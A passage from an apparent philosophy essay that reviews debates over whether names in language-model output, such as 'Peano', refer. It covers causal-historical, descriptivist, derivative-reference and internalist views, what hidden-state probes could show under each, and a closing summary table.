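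Koch doesn't discuss this objection, but his account suggests a reply. The problem concerns how people first gave the word its reference. They had the intentions needed to do this, and a model only borrows the result. Ostertag would probably answer that Kripke requires an intention from the borrower too. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't depend on deferring to other users, but he doubts that either condition holds.

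*What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, a later article by Koch, answers objections from the philosopher Mitchell Green. Green agrees that models' words refer, but he rejects the claim that models apply words just as the writers of their training text do. He argues that models learn by placing pieces of words in a vector space, which is apparently not how people learn, and that they can't see that a beach ball is red and perhaps can't even issue a warning. Koch replies that his comparison was about what models do with names, not how they do it. He adds that a person who can't apologise, or can't recognise Peano by sight, can still refer to Peano.

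Green's alternative relies on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is roughly the act of uttering words as words of a language. A Swahili sentence keeps its meaning when someone utters it with its grammar in mind but doesn't know what it means, whereas dust that settles into the same letters isn't a sentence. Since models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that their words have their usual meaning and reference. Koch objects that a phatic act also requires an intention, because a cough that happens to sound like "go" isn't the word "go". He also invents the name "Buguhajorishka" and argues that if somebody happens to have this name, he hasn't referred to that person, however good his grammar is. This objection seems strong, since knowledge of grammar can't connect a name with one bearer rather than another.

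Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that training connects a model to any chain of uses. He compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in his philosophy books, where it makes no difference what the philosophers meant, and argues that in both cases the text is only data about words. But unlike someone who has counted a word, a trained model goes on to use names as the writers did. It writes "Peano" where they would have, and would write another name if they had used another. Koch's argument requires only this continuity. Wheeler also relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which he treats as a summary of public documents, not as introspection.

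Wheeler nonetheless thinks that a model's words can refer, because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers. The name "Samuel" in a bank's automatic email refers to a particular customer even if nobody at the bank has him in mind, and a thermostat's display can be true although the thermostat has no intentions. But Wheeler also thinks that ChatGPT handles names much as Searle's theory describes, by using detailed descriptions to work out who is meant. A model with no identifying facts about Peano would lack those descriptions. The model's "Peano" might still refer, just as a thermostat with a broken sensor displays a false temperature rather than a meaningless number.

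### Copied names and newly coined ones

On Mandelkern and Linzen's reading, Lederman and Mahowald deny that models belong to our community of speakers but hold that the models' words still refer. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic reference, which Lederman and Mahowald define as something only a being with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The word on printed copies of the page has derivative reference, because the copies are causally connected to the original in the right way. The same is true of a photocopy made by accident, when a loose page falls into a faulty machine. The word on the photocopy refers to Shakespeare even though the photocopier encodes no facts about him.

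They extend this to a very simple language model that copies single words at random from its training text. Its "Shakespeare" also refers to the poet. But if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they hold that the string isn't a meaningful sentence, because nothing in the training text explains the order of the words. A slightly better program takes a real sentence and replaces the name, which might give "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original sentence.

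If this is right, a word can refer even when the system that produced it has no facts about the bearer, identifying or otherwise. The comparison is less exact for a modern model, which produces "Peano" from weights shaped by all the occurrences of the name in its training text, rather than by copying one of them. If a name has many bearers, it may be unclear which original the output derives from.

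Newly coined names are a harder case. Suppose a model writes two poems, makes up a name for each, and then compares them by name. No earlier text uses these names for these poems, so the model's reference can't derive from earlier use. Lederman and Mahowald think a smooth explanation would be that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions of a limited kind. They rely on interpretationism, the view that a system has such states if and only if they explain its behaviour well. They present the cases as evidence, rather than proof, for anyone who gives this view some credence.

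Koch also allows that a model could introduce a name with a description, such as "the second poem". He doesn't explain what would replace the decision to adopt the name in a system that has no intentions. But if names can arise this way, identifying facts matter again. A new name has no history to determine what it refers to, so it can refer to the second poem only if something distinguishes that poem from the first. The identifying fact would usually be in the conversation, so a probe for facts from training wouldn't find it.

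### Do words refer at all?

Baggio and Murphy grant that the argument from history has some force for names and for terms such as "water", but object that these are a small part of language. They ask what the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead back to, what place a language model's "here" could pick out, and who "us" and "them" are in its output. Koch argues that the history of a word can also fix the reference of many other general terms, including "money" and "point guard". That still leaves out "here" and "us", but this matters little for entity probes, which mostly concern names.

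They also point out that models process tokens, which needn't have histories of their own. One tokenizer splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". But a printed name has a history of reference even though its letters don't, so GPT-2's three pieces of "Napoleon" could also make up a name with a history.

Their deeper objection comes from internalism, the view that the meaning of a word lies in the minds of its users. They argue that it is people who refer, rather than words. Luke's message and the ants' trail have the same shapes, and on their view the difference lies in the reader, who suspects that Luke meant something. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that the difference lies in how the shapes came about. A reader who took the trail for a message and then saw the ants would no longer think that anyone had made a mistake about Peano. This reaction doesn't settle the matter, because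 both sides can explain it. Internalists can say that the reader's assumptions changed, and Mandelkern and Linzen can say that the reader discovered a fact about the trail.

Baggio and Murphy conclude that neither models nor their words refer, but they suggest that a model's text can still be about whatever it would be about if a human had written it. The distinction would probably make little practical difference to someone checking the sentence that places Peano in Bologna, because the sentence would be about Peano whether or not the model encoded anything that identifies him.

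### What description theorists can reply

Defenders of the description theory can reply that their critics considered the wrong descriptions. According to causal descriptivism, the description that Luke associates with "Peano" is roughly "the person at the origin of the uses from which I got this name". This description fits Peano and not Gödel, so Luke's message comes out false, as it should. Similar descriptions handle Feynman and the beeches. Critics object that the description adds nothing to the causal chain, and that small children use names without having any such thought. Causal descriptivists can answer that the thought is implicit and shows in how people correct themselves. If Luke learned who proved incompleteness, he would admit that he had been wrong about Peano rather than conclude that Peano's real name was Gödel.

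Kipper and Soysal, whom Koch discusses, argue that Kripke's own account implies that reference involves descriptions. In their view, whatever external relation fixes a name's reference, the speaker must intend to refer to the thing that stands in that relation, and this intention contains a description. Koch replies that not every use of a name requires such an intention, since a name keeps its reference as long as the speaker doesn't intend to change it.

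Under causal descriptivism, being the origin of a speaker's uses of "Peano" would count as an identifying fact, because it is true only of Peano. Wikidata doesn't list facts of this kind, and ordinary probes don't look for them. A model might therefore encode this fact even if probes for birthplaces and theorems found nothing. Asking a chatbot to correct itself wouldn't be a good test, because it could have learned from its training text how people correct themselves.

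A weaker requirement is that a speaker must have the right category in mind. This would help with Ostertag's problem, because someone who knows that "water" names a liquid has a reason to exclude oxygen, and someone who knows that "Peano" names a person can exclude his face. Wheeler, following Kripke, gives an apparent counterexample in which someone overhears a conversation about Botticelli and thinks Botticelli is a kind of pasta, but can still report that the others were talking about Botticelli. Perhaps only the people who first fix a name's reference need the right category.

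Models should meet this demand easily. Telling apart four equally common types of entity, such as players, films, songs and cities, takes only 2 bits, far less than picking out one person. GPT-J's top words for "Joe Montana" included "quarterback", which is more specific than the demand requires. If a well-controlled test found that a model encoded nothing about whether "Peano" named a person or a place, that would count against reference on this view.

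### Why a positive result doesn't settle it either

The probe that decodes "proved incompleteness" from "Peano" shows that a model can link a name to a fact that identifies someone else. Even a fact about the right person may not be what makes the name refer. Wheeler considers an exact duplicate of a language model that comes into existence by accident, without training on human writing. Every probe would give the same results on both models. If reference depends on history, the original's "Peano" refers but the duplicate's doesn't, so measuring hidden states could not by itself establish that a name refers.

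A probe also gets its connection with the world from the investigator's labels. The label "proved incompleteness" refers to a particular proof because people use those words for it. The probe's success shows that the model distinguishes the names with this label from the others, but the accidental duplicate would distinguish them just as well.

On the description theory, a positive result comes closest to settling whether a model refers, but the recovered fact may not belong to the description that fixes the reference, and the model may encode the fact without associating it with the name as a speaker does. Speaker reference would also require an intention to talk about someone, which a model can lack even if it encodes that Peano taught in Turin.

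The table shows how each kind of probe would bear on whether a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano. The last column assumes that the null result is correct and that the name is established.

| Theory | Recognition of the name | Sameness of entity | Identifying facts | If the model encodes no identifying fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description theory | No bearing | Shows whether facts about two people are mixed | Determine the referent, if encoding counts as association | The name doesn't refer |
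| Causal-historical theory | No bearing | Helps to show which bearer of a shared name is meant | No bearing | Nothing follows |
| Dominant source of information, or mental files | Weak evidence that the model stores something under the name | Shows whether there is one file or two | Show what the file contains, not where it came from | Nothing follows, unless the model has no information at all under the name |
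| Causal descriptivism | No bearing | Helps to show which bearer is meant | Only being at the origin of the name counts | Ordinary tests leave this fact open, but without it the name doesn't refer |
| Causal history plus the right category | No bearing | Helps to show which bearer is meant | Not needed, since the category is enough | Nothing follows, if the model encodes the category |
| Designers' intentions | No bearing | Shows whether the model tells two bearers apart | Show how the model works out who is meant | The design has failed for this name, though the name may still refer |
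| Derivative reference | No bearing | May help to show which original the name derives from | No bearing | Nothing follows, as with a photocopier |
| Internalism | No bearing | No bearing | No bearing | Nothing follows, because words don't refer in any case |
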